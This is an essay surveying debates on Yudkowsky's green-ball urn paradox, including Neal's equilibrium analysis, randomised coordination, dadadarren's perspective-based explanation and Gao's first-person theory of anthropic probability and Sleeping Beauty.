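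Taylor also considers what happens if everyone means to refuse but mistakenly says yes 1% of the time. A green-ball holder's chance of being pivotal is then 0.01 if the urn is mostly red and 0.01¹⁷, or practically zero, if it is mostly green, so she should refuse. Taylor concludes that always saying no is a "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium, meaning a stable arrangement that remains worth following when players make rare mistakes. But if everyone means to say yes and mistakenly says no 1% of the time, each green-ball holder should still say yes, since that is worth $3.96. Both equilibria therefore pass the test, including the one that is worse for the group. To prefer refusal, someone has to compare the group's totals, which are $0 if everyone refuses and −$20 if everyone says yes.

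The group's total when everybody says yes on green with the same probability *p* shows why a player reasoning alone can miss this:

G(*p*) = ½ × 12 × *p*¹⁸ − ½ × 52 × *p*² = 6*p*¹⁸ − 26*p*².

Its slope is 108*p*¹⁷ − 52*p*, which is F(*p*) multiplied by ten, the average number of green-ball holders. A player's incentive therefore always points in the direction that would improve the group's result if everyone moved a little that way. The policies near universal yes are worse than universal yes itself, with the group losing $20.48 a game at *p* = 0.99 and $21.09 at 0.955. The losses shrink only below 0.955, and they reach zero at *p* = 0. The players would have to pass through worse policies to get from the bad policy to the good one, and none of them has a reason to start.

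Ape in the coat noticed that Neal's graph is highest at *p* = 1 and objected that this can't mean people should always take the bet. Ape in the coat also asked whether a group could do better by saying yes 90% or 99% of the time than by refusing. It couldn't, because G is negative for every *p* above zero. The graph showed F, which one player can use to decide how to respond to the others, but which doesn't rank policies for the whole group.

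Refusal is still much more robust than acceptance. A green-ball holder should say no unless she thinks each of the others is more than 95.5% likely to say yes, and she would need a strong reason to think that when twenty people have just agreed to say no.

Similar results are familiar in voting theory. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) shows that when voters want the same outcome but have different information, and sincere voting would lead them to good decisions, there are also equilibria with equally good results. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing her vote alone. Voters may not end up in a good equilibrium even if one exists, but in the urn game the players can agree on one beforehand, and Neal's calculation gives them no reason to abandon it.

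### When the best common rule is random

Neal also reverses the payoffs. The group now wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one, again only if every green-ball holder says yes. It loses $12 with the mostly green urn and wins $52 with the mostly red one, so beforehand, always saying yes is worth $20 a game on average. Yet a green-ball holder who is sure that the others will say yes values the bet at −$5.60 and refuses, so this version seems to contain the original conflict in reverse.

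But the best common rule is to say yes most of the time, not always. If each player says yes on green with probability *p*, the group gets 26*p*² − 6*p*¹⁸ on average, which peaks at $21.09 when *p* is about 0.955. Both holders in the mostly red case then say yes 91% of the time, while all eighteen in the mostly green case do so only 44% of the time. The group keeps most of its gains and avoids more than half of its losses, because at least one random refusal is more likely among eighteen voters than among two.

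A green-ball holder who expects the others to follow this rule values her own yes at −F(0.955), which is zero. She is indifferent between yes and no, so she again has no incentive to depart from the plan. This is expected at a maximum, because if she strictly preferred yes, the group could gain by having everyone say yes slightly more often.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a general version for teams whose members all receive the same payoff. If a plan is the best of those that treat interchangeable members alike, no member can improve it by changing only her own part. In their example, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If each taxi picks a destination by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing only its own rule. But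 the taxis would do better if one always went to the homes and the other to the workplace. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, whenever the best plan that treats members alike is randomised, the team can do better by letting members do different things.

Neal's players can improve on $21.09 in the same way. Before the draw they name one player, Alice, who will say no if she gets green, and everyone else agrees to say yes. The bet goes ahead exactly when Alice draws red, which happens in a tenth of the games with the mostly green urn and nine tenths of those with the mostly red one:

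½ × 1/10 × (−12) + ½ × 9/10 × 52 = 22.80 dollars.

Nobody is indifferent under this plan. If Alice draws green, saying yes would bring about a bet worth −$5.60, so she prefers to refuse. If Bob draws green, his answer matters only if Alice drew red, which is much more likely with the mostly red urn. He values saying yes at +$3.79. Neal's rule is the best available only if all the players must follow the same rule.

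### If a single yes is enough

Ape in the coat replied that a simple change to the betting rule would defeat Neal's solution. The payoffs stay the same, but the bet goes ahead if even one green-ball holder says yes. Always refusing is then no longer stable, because a green-ball holder who expects the others to refuse can force the bet on her own, and she values it at +$5.60. She therefore has an incentive to break the agreement, which Neal had shown was missing from the original game.

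Taylor answered that the players should then say yes a small percentage of the time, since with eighteen chances at least one yes is much more likely than with two. If each says yes with probability *p*, the group gets

6 × (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁸) − 26 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) dollars.

The group makes the most, about $1.09 a game on average, when *p* is about 4.5%. At least one person then says yes in 56% of the games with the mostly green urn but only 9% of those with the mostly red one. Each green-ball holder is again indifferent between yes and no. Apart from a constant $20 in the average payoff, this game is the reversed game with yes and no exchanged, so the best *p* is 100% minus the reversed game's 95.5%. Ape in the coat conceded the point about this variant, but not the wider objection.

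Here too, the group does better by naming one player. If only Alice may say yes, the group makes $2.80 a game. The agreement that everyone will always refuse fails in this variant, but it was never the group's best plan under this rule, so its failure doesn't show that individual reasoning conflicts with the best plan.

### A fine for conflicting answers

Yudkowsky explains his $50 fine in the post that opened the discussion *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*. He meant the fine to help followers of CDT, who might otherwise struggle to work out that their copies would answer as they do.

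For twenty people the fine comes to $1,000. A green-ball holder who expects the others to refuse now loses the group that much by saying yes, whereas without the fine she would have lost it nothing. Taylor and Neal both observe that this only strengthens her reason to keep the agreement. But the fine reinforces the bad outcome, in which everyone says yes, just as much. If she expects the others to say yes, joining them is worth $5.60 and refusing costs $1,000. The fine gives the players a strong motive to answer alike but doesn't determine which answer they should give.

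Neal thinks the fine is unhelpful in general because, in the reversed game, the players do best when they sometimes disagree. A fine for disagreeing makes both the random refusals and Alice's special role far too expensive, so the players' best remaining option is to always say yes, which gives $20. Ape in the coat objected that the reversed game without a fine is a different problem from the original game with one. That is fair, since the reversed game doesn't change what the players should do in the original, where refusing is best with or without the fine.

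### Is indifference a good enough reason?

In the reversed game, a player who is supposed to say yes 95.5% of the time expects to do equally well by always saying yes or never saying it. Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* that, on the usual Bayesian picture, randomising is permissible only when the options look equally attractive, and is then one permissible choice among several. Neal calls it "somewhat disappointing" that his analysis is compatible with the best rule but doesn't recommend following it, and he suggests that Bayesian decision theory needs some elaboration for such cases.

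Dadadarren shares Neal's doubts about the premise that everyone answers alike, and also asks why a player should assume that the others will stick to the plan. If she thinks they have departed from it, she should too. Even if they do stick to it, she is now free to answer however she likes, although under the original plan she had to say yes with a definite probability.

In the reversed game, the worry about others departing is less serious than it looks, because her best response works against the departure. If she thinks the others say yes only 90% of the time, her own yes is worth +$2.88, so she does better to say yes. If she thinks they say yes 99% of the time, it is worth −$3.96, so she does better to refuse. In the original game, 0.955 is a tipping point, and incentives on either side push the players further away from it.

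Game theorists also have a standard defence of plans that rest on indifference, John Harsanyi's purification theorem. *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games* (Barton, 2026) explains that people usually have small private preferences, so almost everyone has a definite favourite among options that the model treats as equal. Together, their choices come out in roughly the proportions that the random plan required. In the reversed urn game, some players might slightly enjoy saying yes and others saying no, so no player would need to randomise just to follow the plan. If the share of yes answers strayed far from 95.5%, the money at stake would outweigh these small tastes and bring the share back.

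Barton shows that the defence fails for some well-known equilibria, in which indifferent agents must act on information that has no bearing on their own payoffs. In one of his examples, a seller knows which product would suit a customer. The customer follows a recommendation only if the seller burns as much money as the sale would earn, so every recommendation leaves the seller equally well off and the seller has no reason to lie. But if the customer doesn't know the profit on each product, the seller will almost certainly prefer one recommendation, whatever would suit the customer, and will no longer give honest advice. The reversed urn game avoids this problem because a player doesn't have to act on information irrelevant to her own payoff. She can follow her slight preference, and the others' uncertainty about it replaces the dice.

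Indifference matters even less in the original game. A green-ball holder is indifferent if she is certain that the others will refuse, but even a slight chance that one of them will accept on her own gives the holder a reason to refuse.

### Players who cannot differ

Ape in the coat's broader complaint is that Neal solved a more convenient problem than the original, which didn't say that the players act independently and gave them time to settle on a coordinated policy. Neal replies that if the problem stipulates that players can't change their minds after drawing green, there is nothing left to explain. He suspects that Ape in the coat wants to rule out people with green balls acting differently from one another, as real people often do.

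Neal has the stronger argument in the case of twenty people with marbles. An agreement reached beforehand is a reason to expect similar answers, but the expected answer is no. In 2009, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post was similarly suspicious of the idea that the others will think as you do and that your decision will settle theirs. The commenter proposed assigning probabilities to the different ways the others might be reasoning, and Neal's *p* is a simple version of that.

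Exact copies are a harder case for Neal. If every green-ball holder runs the same deterministic program on the same input, they can't give different answers, so a *p* of 0.9 describes no possible outcome. Neal says we can learn almost nothing about actual people from such a case. He doubts we could learn much even about people who were computer programs, since he sees no reason to run a program more than once on exactly the same input. Duplicate runs might guard against hardware faults, but then it would be odd to count them as separate people. Ape in the coat replies that it is misguided to call a scenario unrealistic when anyone can implement it in code today.

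Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, describe running many copies of one program as the standard design for teams of similar agents in machine learning. The copies usually receive different inputs, as Neal would expect, but sometimes their situations are identical in every way that matters. The paper tests this case with a game in which two agents score only if they choose different actions. A shared deterministic rule gives both agents the same action, and the deterministic methods in the experiment succeeded only about half the time, no better than guessing. When each agent drew its own random number and could see the other's, they succeeded every time.

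So identical programs can follow Neal's random rules if each has its own source of random numbers. They could even draw lots before the game to decide which of them will play Alice's part. These methods work for copies in the reversed game and the single-yes variant. They don't help in the original game, where the best rule is for everyone to refuse and the copies have no need to differ. The remaining question there is whether a copy may treat her own answer as settling the others'. If she may, her yes comes with everybody's yes, so *p* is effectively 1 and the result is again +$5.60.

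Defenders of such thought experiments say that the resemblance needn't be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) responds to the objection that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves by using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other but do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The paper argues that it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to make the same choice as you 90% of the time.

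Suppose a green-ball holder in the urn game follows EDT and takes her own yes as evidence that each of the other players has a 90% chance of saying yes, independently of the rest. Neal's formula still applies, with *p* as the probability that another player says yes given that she does. Her yes then has an expected value of −$2.88, so she refuses. EDT would favor breaking the agreement only if *p* were above 95.5%, because seventeen other people may have to match her rather than one. Both CDT and EDT can therefore support the agreement when players are merely similar.

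This depends on the assumption that the others answer independently, and here Neal's case is more fragile than his graph suggests. The reasoning that leads from 0.9 to yes is the same for every green-ball holder. If it persuades one of them, it may well persuade them all. Suppose a player who follows CDT thinks there is a 2% chance that it has won over everyone else with a green ball, whichever urn was used, and that otherwise each of them has a separate 1% chance of lapsing. Her yes is then worth

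0.02 × 5.60 − 0.98 × 0.052 = +0.06 dollars,

so she should say yes, although each of the others is about 97% likely to refuse. With the same 3% chance of a yes from each of them but no connection between their lapses, her yes would be worth about −16 cents. Lapses by individuals give her a reason to keep the agreement, and a chance that everyone else has switched together gives her a reason to break it.

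## How does the perspective-based explanation remove the conflict?

Neal's defence of the agreement depends on what a green-ball holder expects of the others, and it weakens if she suspects that the argument for accepting has persuaded them all. Dadadarren's explanation, in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, doesn't depend on those expectations. He holds that refusing is still the best plan for the group after the draw, even if every player now expects the others to accept and is right to accept herself. "Refuse" and "accept" answer different questions. He thinks they look like a change of mind only because people describing the game slip from one question to the other.

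This explanation rests on a general theory of two perspectives. Someone who takes the first-person perspective reasons as one particular person and can use "I" and "now". Someone who takes the impartial perspective describes all the players alike and can't single one out as "I". Dadadarren treats the first-person perspective as basic and holds that an argument must stay within one perspective throughout. *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Gao, 2018) defends the same theory, and Gao apparently writes as dadadarren.

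### Two pairs of questions

Someone who watches the urn game without taking part should give the mostly green urn a probability of 0.5. She should also decline a bet that wins $12 if the game uses that urn and loses $52 if it doesn't. Learning that some unspecified participant holds a green ball changes neither answer, because both urns contain at least two green balls and so she already knew that someone would hold one.

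If a participant can bet for herself alone, to win about $1 or lose about $3, she declines before the draw and accepts once a green ball has raised her probability of winning to 0.9.

Both stories make sense on their own. The outsider learns nothing new, so she keeps her opinion. The participant learns something new and changes her mind about a bet of her own, as she could have planned to do. According to dadadarren, the paradox comes from combining the outsider's answer before the draw with the participant's answer after it, and treating the two as one agent's successive opinions about one bet.

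A commenter under the post objected that the participant's 0.9 is misleading because the number of people who see green differs between the urns, much as the number of wakings differs in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Dadadarren replied that the urn game contains a real random draw that treats every player alike, so a participant can take it for granted who she is and update on her ball as usual. But no draw determines which of Beauty's wakings is the present one. Dadadarren rejects both SSA and SIA, but he can still accept the 0.9 because the calculation uses neither.

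### A strategy for everyone and a strategy for one

Each perspective goes with a different kind of decision. A coordination strategy is one rule chosen for all the players together to maximise the group's result, so choosing it also determines what the others do. A personal strategy is one player's choice of her own act, taking the others' acts as given.

Dadadarren guesses that most people arrive at the plan to refuse by looking for a coordination strategy. The bet loses money on average, so at least one green-ball holder has to say no in every game. Nobody knows in advance who will hold green, and the players can't talk after the draw, so the plan is for everyone to refuse. (Nineteen refusals would be enough, since at least two players always hold green.) This reasoning doesn't take any particular player's point of view. It is as if an outsider made the decision and the participants only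 carried it out.

A player with no agreement to rely on could also settle on "no" before the draw, but by different reasoning. She would ask which answer serves her best given what the others are likely to do, and find that everyone answering "no" is one of the stable arrangements. Because both methods can lead to the same answer, the difference between them is easy to miss.

Suppose a player draws a green ball and asks again what rule all twenty players should follow. According to dadadarren, she can't use the fact that the green ball is hers, because "I" doesn't refer to anyone from an impartial perspective. She can use only the fact that somebody has a green ball, so the probability is still 0.5, the common bet is still worth −$20, and the rule is still to refuse.

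Her own probability of 0.9 is just as sound, and he says she should base all her own decisions on it. But she can't use it to change the plan, because the plan is an agreement that all the participants reached by reasoning impartially, not a decision of her own.

A player who draws red values the bet at −$45.60. If every player could rewrite the common rule based on the colour of her own ball, those with green would write "accept", those with red would write "refuse", and the group would no longer have a common rule. The group can keep a common rule by basing it only on what all twenty players know. This is a more practical reason for leaving out the colour of one's own ball than the one dadadarren gives, and it requires no special theory about "I". But it doesn't completely protect the plan, because only the green-ball holders vote, and they would all have written "accept".

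### What makes the two decisions look like one

Several features of the game make a personal decision look like a decision for the group. Each player receives a twentieth of the total, so anything that raises the total raises her share in proportion. No player has to consider her individual circumstances, and it seems obvious that the best strategy for the group is also the best for her.

The unanimity rule and, in some versions, the fine for conflicting answers make the separate answers look like a single decision.

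Finally, Dadadarren agrees with Neal that the inconsistency disappears without the assumption that all green-ball holders will answer alike. He doesn't say that the assumption is false, or even unlikely, and he thinks its truth is irrelevant. He objects that it lets a player treat her own answer as everybody's. She calculates +$5.60 with her own probability, predicts that the others will do the same, and then mistakes this prediction for a new plan. A coordination strategy, he writes, "should prescribe instead of describe". Her prediction that everyone will say yes may be right, but it doesn't show that yes is the best answer to prescribe to everyone.

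Dadadarren had made a related complaint in the 2023 post *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*. People sometimes defend a probability about themselves, such as the probability of being among the first 90% of humans ever born, by arguing that the group would do better if every observer in their situation acted on it. Dadadarren objects that the probability is about "I", so the matching decision should concern that person's own reward. The argument instead measures the whole group's reward, even though one member's decision doesn't affect the others' decisions or rewards. Armstrong takes the opposite approach and builds a decision theory on beliefs about how an agent's decision is linked to other agents' decisions.

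To separate the two decisions again, dadadarren changes who gets the money. Suppose only the red-ball holders share the group's gains and losses. With the mostly green urn, two people split $12 and get $6 each. With the mostly red urn, eighteen people split a loss of $52, or about $2.89 each. If everybody says yes on green, a player's average result per game, seen from before the draw, is

½ × 2/20 × 6 − ½ × 18/20 × 2.89 = −1 dollar,

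the same as in the original game, so the players again agree to refuse. But a player who then draws green has no money at stake. As far as her own interest goes she may say whatever she likes, while the coordination strategy still requires her to say no. Dadadarren supposes that the same twenty people play many rounds, which gives them a motive to keep to the agreement. Hardly anybody would describe this player's indifference as a new and better plan for the group.

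The variant clearly shows that a personal strategy and a coordination strategy can differ. It is less clear that the variant explains the original game, because it gives the green-ball holder an interest that differs from the group's. If she cared about the group's total instead of her own payoff, her expected value would again be +$5.60.

### When everyone is right to say yes

The most awkward case for the explanation is in a footnote to dadadarren's own post. After the draw, each green-ball holder assumes that all the others will say yes. Using her probability of 0.9, she calculates that saying yes is worth $5.60 to the group and 28 cents to herself, while saying no is worth nothing, so she says yes. The others reason the same way, so every player's assumption is true and each has given the answer that is best for her. Together they lose an average of $20 a game, when they could have lost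 nothing.

No player could have avoided the loss alone. As in the charity example, a player who refuses on principle while the others keep saying yes only adds to the loss. Her own share rises from $1 to $1.14 a game, so saying yes keeps her loss as low as she alone can make it.

Dadadarren says this is not the reflective inconsistency that the explanation was supposed to remove. The best coordination strategy has not changed, and players who were still committed to it would have refused. The players who did worse had stopped coordinating and were each deciding for themselves, based on an assumption about the others that was unfortunate but correct.

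"Failure to coordinate" is a good name for what happened. Unlike the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these players want the same thing, but they end up in the worse of the two stable arrangements because of what they expect of one another.

There is also an inconsistency if any individual judgement has been reversed. To check, one can ask each question both before and after the draw, holding everything else fixed. The table gives the answers, with all amounts given as group averages.

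| What the player is choosing | Before the draw | After she draws green |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for all twenty players | Refuse: accepting is worth −$20 | Refuse: accepting is still worth −$20 |
| Her own answer on green, if the others will refuse | Either: it makes no difference | Either: it makes no difference |
| Her own answer on green, if the others will accept | Accept: better by $2.80 | Accept: better by $5.60 |

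No row contains a reversal. The amounts in the bottom row differ only because a player draws green in half of all games, so a plan for green is worth half as much before the draw. A reversal appears only if someone moves from the top left answer to the bottom right one, which changes both what she is choosing and what she assumes about the other players.

This is a real defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it relies on the answer at the top right. The player has drawn green and believes there is a 0.9 probability that the urn is mostly green. Dadadarren says she should still value the common rule at −$20, and most objections to his account concern her reasons for doing so.

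### Losing money over a hundred games

One commenter objected that a player who updates on green will lose money on average after a hundred games, so it is better not to update. Dadadarren called the arithmetic trivial and said that the hard part is justifying the advice not to update, given that almost nobody disputes the probability of 0.9. One could adopt a new decision theory such as UDT, or choose between two probabilities according to the terms of the bet, as Ape in the coat does. Dadadarren prefers to keep CDT and ordinary probability theory and distinguish the two strategies.

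Another commenter pictured the hundred games as a table with a column for each game and a row for each player. If everyone says yes, the group makes about $280 over the games in which any given player draws green, yet it loses $2,000 over all hundred. The commenter found it strange that one answer could be best for each of these twenty overlapping sets of games but bad for all the games together. This can happen because each profitable game belongs to eighteen of the sets and each losing game to only two.

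Dadadarren denies that the group's loss of $2,000 counts against any one player's use of 0.9. He supposes that all the other participants have decided to say yes. A player who uses 0.9 then joins them and loses $100 over the hundred games, while one who uses 0.5 refuses and loses $114. The group's loss comes from everybody's answers together. He accepts that it shows the common rule is bad, and he thinks a common rule should be judged impartially, with a probability of 0.5.

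This reply is convincing for a player who can change everyone's rule. If she declined to change it because of her probability of 0.9, her mistake would cost $20 a game. But a player who can change only her own answer is right to use 0.9 to work out what that answer is worth.

### Which perspective should a player act from?

A more sympathetic commenter accepted the ban on mixing perspectives but had no good way to decide which one to use for each problem. The commenter thought that acting on 0.9 was not in the player's own interest, because in the games where she draws red she pays for the decisions of people who reasoned just as she would have on green. The commenter added that the universe is indifferent to anyone's choice of perspective, and saw only two options. A player could calculate the outcomes from both perspectives, including the relevant cases that didn't happen, although it is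 hard to say which cases are relevant. Or she could accept predictably bad results, as people do in many real equilibria.

Dadadarren replied that her losses in the red-ball games count against her saying yes on green only if her decision also determines what other people do on green. If it does, she is choosing a coordination strategy for everyone and should use 0.5. If it doesn't, her answer doesn't cause those losses, and she should use 0.9. Her probability therefore depends on her perspective, which depends on what she is choosing.

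He thinks this rule gives his account an advantage over Ape in the coat's, which he had said worked back from the bets to the probability. His rule is the same for every problem, so anyone can work out its implications in advance. He accepts some that many people dislike, such as that Beauty's question "what is the probability that today is Monday?" has no answer. Ape in the coat asked in return what the first-person perspective contributes, since one can get both probabilities without adding anything basic about "I".

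The rule matches a probability to each decision, which answers part of the commenter's question, but it doesn't determine which decision a player should make. Two players with green balls, the same beliefs and the same goals could ask different questions, one choosing for the group and the other for herself, and dadadarren could fault neither of them. This hardly matters if they are certain that the others will refuse, because then either answer has the same result. But if they think the others will accept, one will say no and the other yes, and by their shared probability the refusal costs the group an expected $5.60.

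A weaker objection is that the amount of money that changes hands doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. This is true, but the amount does depend on how many people's answers change, so a calculation about one answer and a calculation about twenty can give different results and both be correct.

### Where does the outsider come from?

Another commenter asked where the differing perspectives come from. Individual participants make all the decisions in the game, and each knows the colour of her own ball. An outsider who knew only that somebody held a green ball, and who could overrule the participants, would stop the bet, but the game has no such outsider.

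Dadadarren granted that no outsider forces anyone to do anything. He replied that by committing to coordinate, the participants have in effect committed to the move an outsider would choose. They therefore adopt the impartial perspective by agreeing to coordinate. This makes the explanation less mysterious, but it also means that a green-ball holder's reason to refuse comes from the commitment, not from the perspective.

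The commenter also described another kind of outsider, who asks whether a green ball went to someone with blonde hair, a mole on the left cheek, a red shirt and so on, with enough details to fit exactly one participant. If the answer is yes, this outsider should make the participants take the bet. Dadadarren replied that the example comes from full non-indexical conditioning, a theory he rejects, in which people update on everything they know but describe it without words such as "I" and "now". He did not discuss the example further.

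It deserved a fuller answer. The outsider in the example is impartial, has no ball and never says "I", but her probability is still 0.9, so that probability doesn't depend on the first-person perspective. The outsider in dadadarren's own pair of questions stays at 0.5 because she knows less than the participant.

Dadadarren describes a case in which people who share all their information still disagree, and his post on the urn game refers back to it. In *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning*, he imagines that you go to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, you and an exact clone wake in two identical rooms, one in each. If it lands heads, you wake in one of the rooms and the other is empty. A friend picks a room at random and finds you in it. She gives heads a probability of 1/3, because she was certain to find someone after tails but had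 only an even chance after heads. He argues that you should stay at 1/2, because she was equally likely to choose your room either way. In his view you are both right, because she is asking about whichever copy is in the room and you are asking about yourself. You can't convey to her which copy you are.

This case relies on copies that no description can tell apart, but the players in the urn game have names and faces. If Alice was to be the outsider's informant from the start, she can tell the outsider "I am Alice, and I drew green", and both of them will move to 0.9. He calls the urn game the less dramatic of the two cases.

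The puzzle can also arise without any participant reasoning about herself. Suppose each of the twenty players is assigned an adviser before the draw. The adviser sees only that player's ball, votes on the player's behalf if it is green, and wants the group to make money. Player 7's adviser learns that player 7 has drawn green, updates her probability to 0.9, assumes that all the other advisers will vote as she does, and calculates an expected gain of $5.60. If all the advisers do this, the group loses an average of $20 a game. Dadadarren could say that the adviser still has a first-person perspective, since player 7 matters to her as "my player". But anybody who learned the same fact about player 7 would also reach 0.9, so the conflict doesn't arise from something that only a first-person perspective can express.

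### One goal and two answers

According to dadadarren, a player may depart from the plan because she is now thinking only for herself. In Gao's account, the first-person perspective is the basis of this self-interest. People care most about their own pains and gains, while an impartial observer has no reason to put one clone's interest above another's.

Yudkowsky's paperclip version challenges this explanation because it makes "my payoff" and "the overall payoff" the same number. An agent who wakes in a green room has no separate interest to consider, yet the value of the bet still rises from −1 paperclip to +0.6.

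The two strategies are still distinct, but the difference has to lie in what the agent is choosing rather than what she wants. If she is choosing a rule for everyone before the experiment, accepting is worth −1 and refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. If she is choosing only her own answer and expects all the others to refuse, accepting makes the answers conflict and destroys 5 paperclips, so she refuses again. If she expects all the others to accept, accepting is worth +0.6 and refusing destroys 5 paperclips, so she accepts. Her goal is the same in all three cases. Agents with no selfish motives can therefore fail to coordinate just as badly as twenty people looking after their own money, so "everyone for themselves" misdescribes the problem.

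This suggests that the idea of perspectives adds rather little to an analysis of what each agent controls, though neither dadadarren nor his critics draw that conclusion. Neal had already taken the others' answers as given and found no reversal in a player's judgement of her own answer. To this, dadadarren adds a separate comparison of common rules, which Neal's formula for a single player leaves out. That comparison explains why the players in the footnote have done badly although none of them has made a mistake. It is useful, but it requires only distinguishing one player's answer from a rule for all of them.

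The difference depends on which cases a choice governs, not just on whether it sets one answer or everyone's. Suppose an agent wakes in a green room and discovers that she alone can set everyone's answer, a power she got independently of her room's colour. She should accept even though she is choosing for everyone, like the lone player who could force the bet in the urn game. A rule agreed in advance is different because it is also in force when she wakes in a red room and other copies apply it. Its value of −1 comes from including those cases. Talk of an impartial perspective can point to this fact, but describing the cases covered is plainer.

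Asking that also removes the need to give the common rule its own probability. The commenter with the table of a hundred games noticed that a person who has drawn red can believe both that the urn is probably mostly red and that people who are 90% sure of the opposite should refuse the bet. An outsider who gives a mostly green urn a probability of 0.5 can agree, and so can a green-ball holder who gives it 0.9. They disagree about the urn in this game but agree about the rule because they all judge it by what it earns over all the games it covers. The green-ball holder can keep her own perspective and her 0.9 and still see that universal refusal is the better rule.

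She may still ask why she should follow it when she knows she did not draw red in this game. According to dadadarren, that depends on whether she is committed to coordinating. The only reason he gives her to be committed is that she may play again with the same people.

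## Can "I" be a basic term that needs no further explanation?

Dadadarren's rule against mixing perspectives comes from a theory Gao developed for puzzles about clones and lost memories. In this theory, "I" and "now" are starting points of reasoning, much like axioms, and no description can replace them. This is a stronger claim than the explanation of the urn game requires.

Gao introduces the idea of "I" as a basic term with a question. You wake alone in an empty room and read on the wall that aliens have made a trillion perfect clones of one human being, that you are one of them, and that the others are in identical rooms. Do you know which one is you? In one sense you obviously do, because you can point to yourself and think "this is me", but you know nothing about yourself that would let an outsider pick you out, so in another sense you don't. Your room number would help the outsider,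 but you don't need it to know which one is you in the first sense.

Gao explains the two answers by saying that every line of reasoning has a centre. From the first-person perspective, the centre is whatever is closest to your own experience, and "I" refers to it directly, regardless of its features. An impartial observer is no closer to you than to any other clone, so she has to tell you apart by your features. She can also put all the clones in one reference class, a group of observers she treats as interchangeable, and ask what fraction of them have red hair. Gao thinks such a class exists only for her. From the first-person perspective, you are one of a kind, so you can't regard yourself as a random member of a group.

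Dadadarren, in *Why am I Me?* (2023), grants that people can usually replace "I" with a name, so "I'm tall" becomes "Dadadarren is tall". This fails when the question is which person "I" am, as in the doomsday argument. The argument is that I am roughly the 100 billionth human, which would be less surprising if there will only ever be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion, so extinction is probably closer than we thought. But dadadarren could not have been born more than a few months earlier than he was. Supposing that I might have been the first human means imagining that "I" am somebody else. He thinks the argument depends on the false assumption that something selected which person I would be.

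### Sleeping Beauty without a random waking

SSA and SIA both treat "I" as a random sample, SSA from actual observers and SIA from possible ones. Gao compares them using an example of Bostrom's. Aliens toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create a clone in each of a thousand numbered rooms, but if it lands tails, they create clones only in rooms 1 to 10. You wake in one of the rooms and later learn that it is room 7. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once after heads, on Monday, and twice after tails, on Monday and Tuesday. The table shows the probability of heads in both examples.

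| Rule | Rooms: on waking | Rooms: after learning "room 7" | Beauty: on waking | Beauty: after learning "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | about 1% | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | about 99% | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gao | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In Gao's account, Beauty can describe her waking in two ways. From her own perspective, she finds that she is awake now, but she could never have found anything else. From an impartial perspective, she can say only that Beauty wakes at least once, which was also certain. Neither fact is evidence about the coin. Learning that it is Monday is not evidence either, since Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands.

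This seems to break a rule of probability. Suppose the experimenters always tell Beauty the day before she goes back to sleep. If it is Monday, Gao wants her to give heads a probability of 1/2. If it is Tuesday, she must give it zero. Her probability before she hears the answer should be the average of the two, by the law that Ape in the coat also applied to the urn game:

P(heads) = P(today is Monday) × ½ + P(today is Tuesday) × 0.

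This comes to 1/2 only if she is already certain that today is Monday, which she has no apparent reason to be.

Gao denies that "today is Monday" has a probability. Beauty understands "today" from the first-person perspective, as the moment she is experiencing, and from that perspective it is the only waking. To place it first or second, she has to look at the wakings impartially, and then she can no longer single out "today". The whole question can't be understood from any single perspective, so there is no probability to put into the equation. Gao's answer of 1/2 depends on this probability not existing, because otherwise the equation would hold and his two values of 1/2 would contradict each other.

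Dadadarren also supports the denial with an argument about frequencies. Suppose someone clones you every night, so that a hundred people wake up with your memories, numbered from 1 to 100, and each of them goes through the same thing the next night. After a hundred nights, nearly everyone alive will remember getting a number above 5 about 95 times, but one person will remember being number 1 every time. Dadadarren argues that you can't expect to be in the majority unless you already think of yourself as a random member of the group. For the person who was always number 1, her record is simply a fact about who she is, rather than a freak event like a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row.

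The theory does better than some of its rivals. Under SSA, if the experimenters tossed Beauty's coin on Monday evening, after she had woken, she would give heads a probability of 2/3 before the fair coin was tossed. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) raises a different problem for others who answer 1/2 throughout. In its example, Beauty wakes on both days and sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday. Under the Halfer Rule, she rules out whatever her evidence excludes and keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion. If she sees heads, she rules out both coins landing tails. Three equally likely combinations remain, and the coins match in only one, so she gives a match a probability of 1/3. She would do the same if she saw tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that her probability will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees, which is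 absurd. Gao's Beauty avoids this because "today's coin" refers directly to one coin, and seeing it gives her no information about the other, so her probability stays at 1/2.

### Drawing a ball and being one of the clones

Dadadarren accepts a green-ball holder's 0.9 because her ball comes from a real draw. In *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* (2023), he distinguishes such cases from those with clones. A hundred people fall asleep in a hallway, and someone carries each of them to a random numbered room. The chance of waking in room 1 is 1%. In another version, a machine goes from room to room, creating one person in each. Dadadarren says that no probability of being in room 1 exists for these people. If the machine creates all hundred in the hallway and someone then assigns them to rooms at random, the chance is 1% again.

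In the hallway, different assignments are different ways the world could turn out. The machine that creates people room by room follows a fixed procedure with one possible result, but someone who knew every detail of it could still wonder which of the hundred people she was. Dadadarren thinks that only this uncertainty about which person one is lacks a probability.

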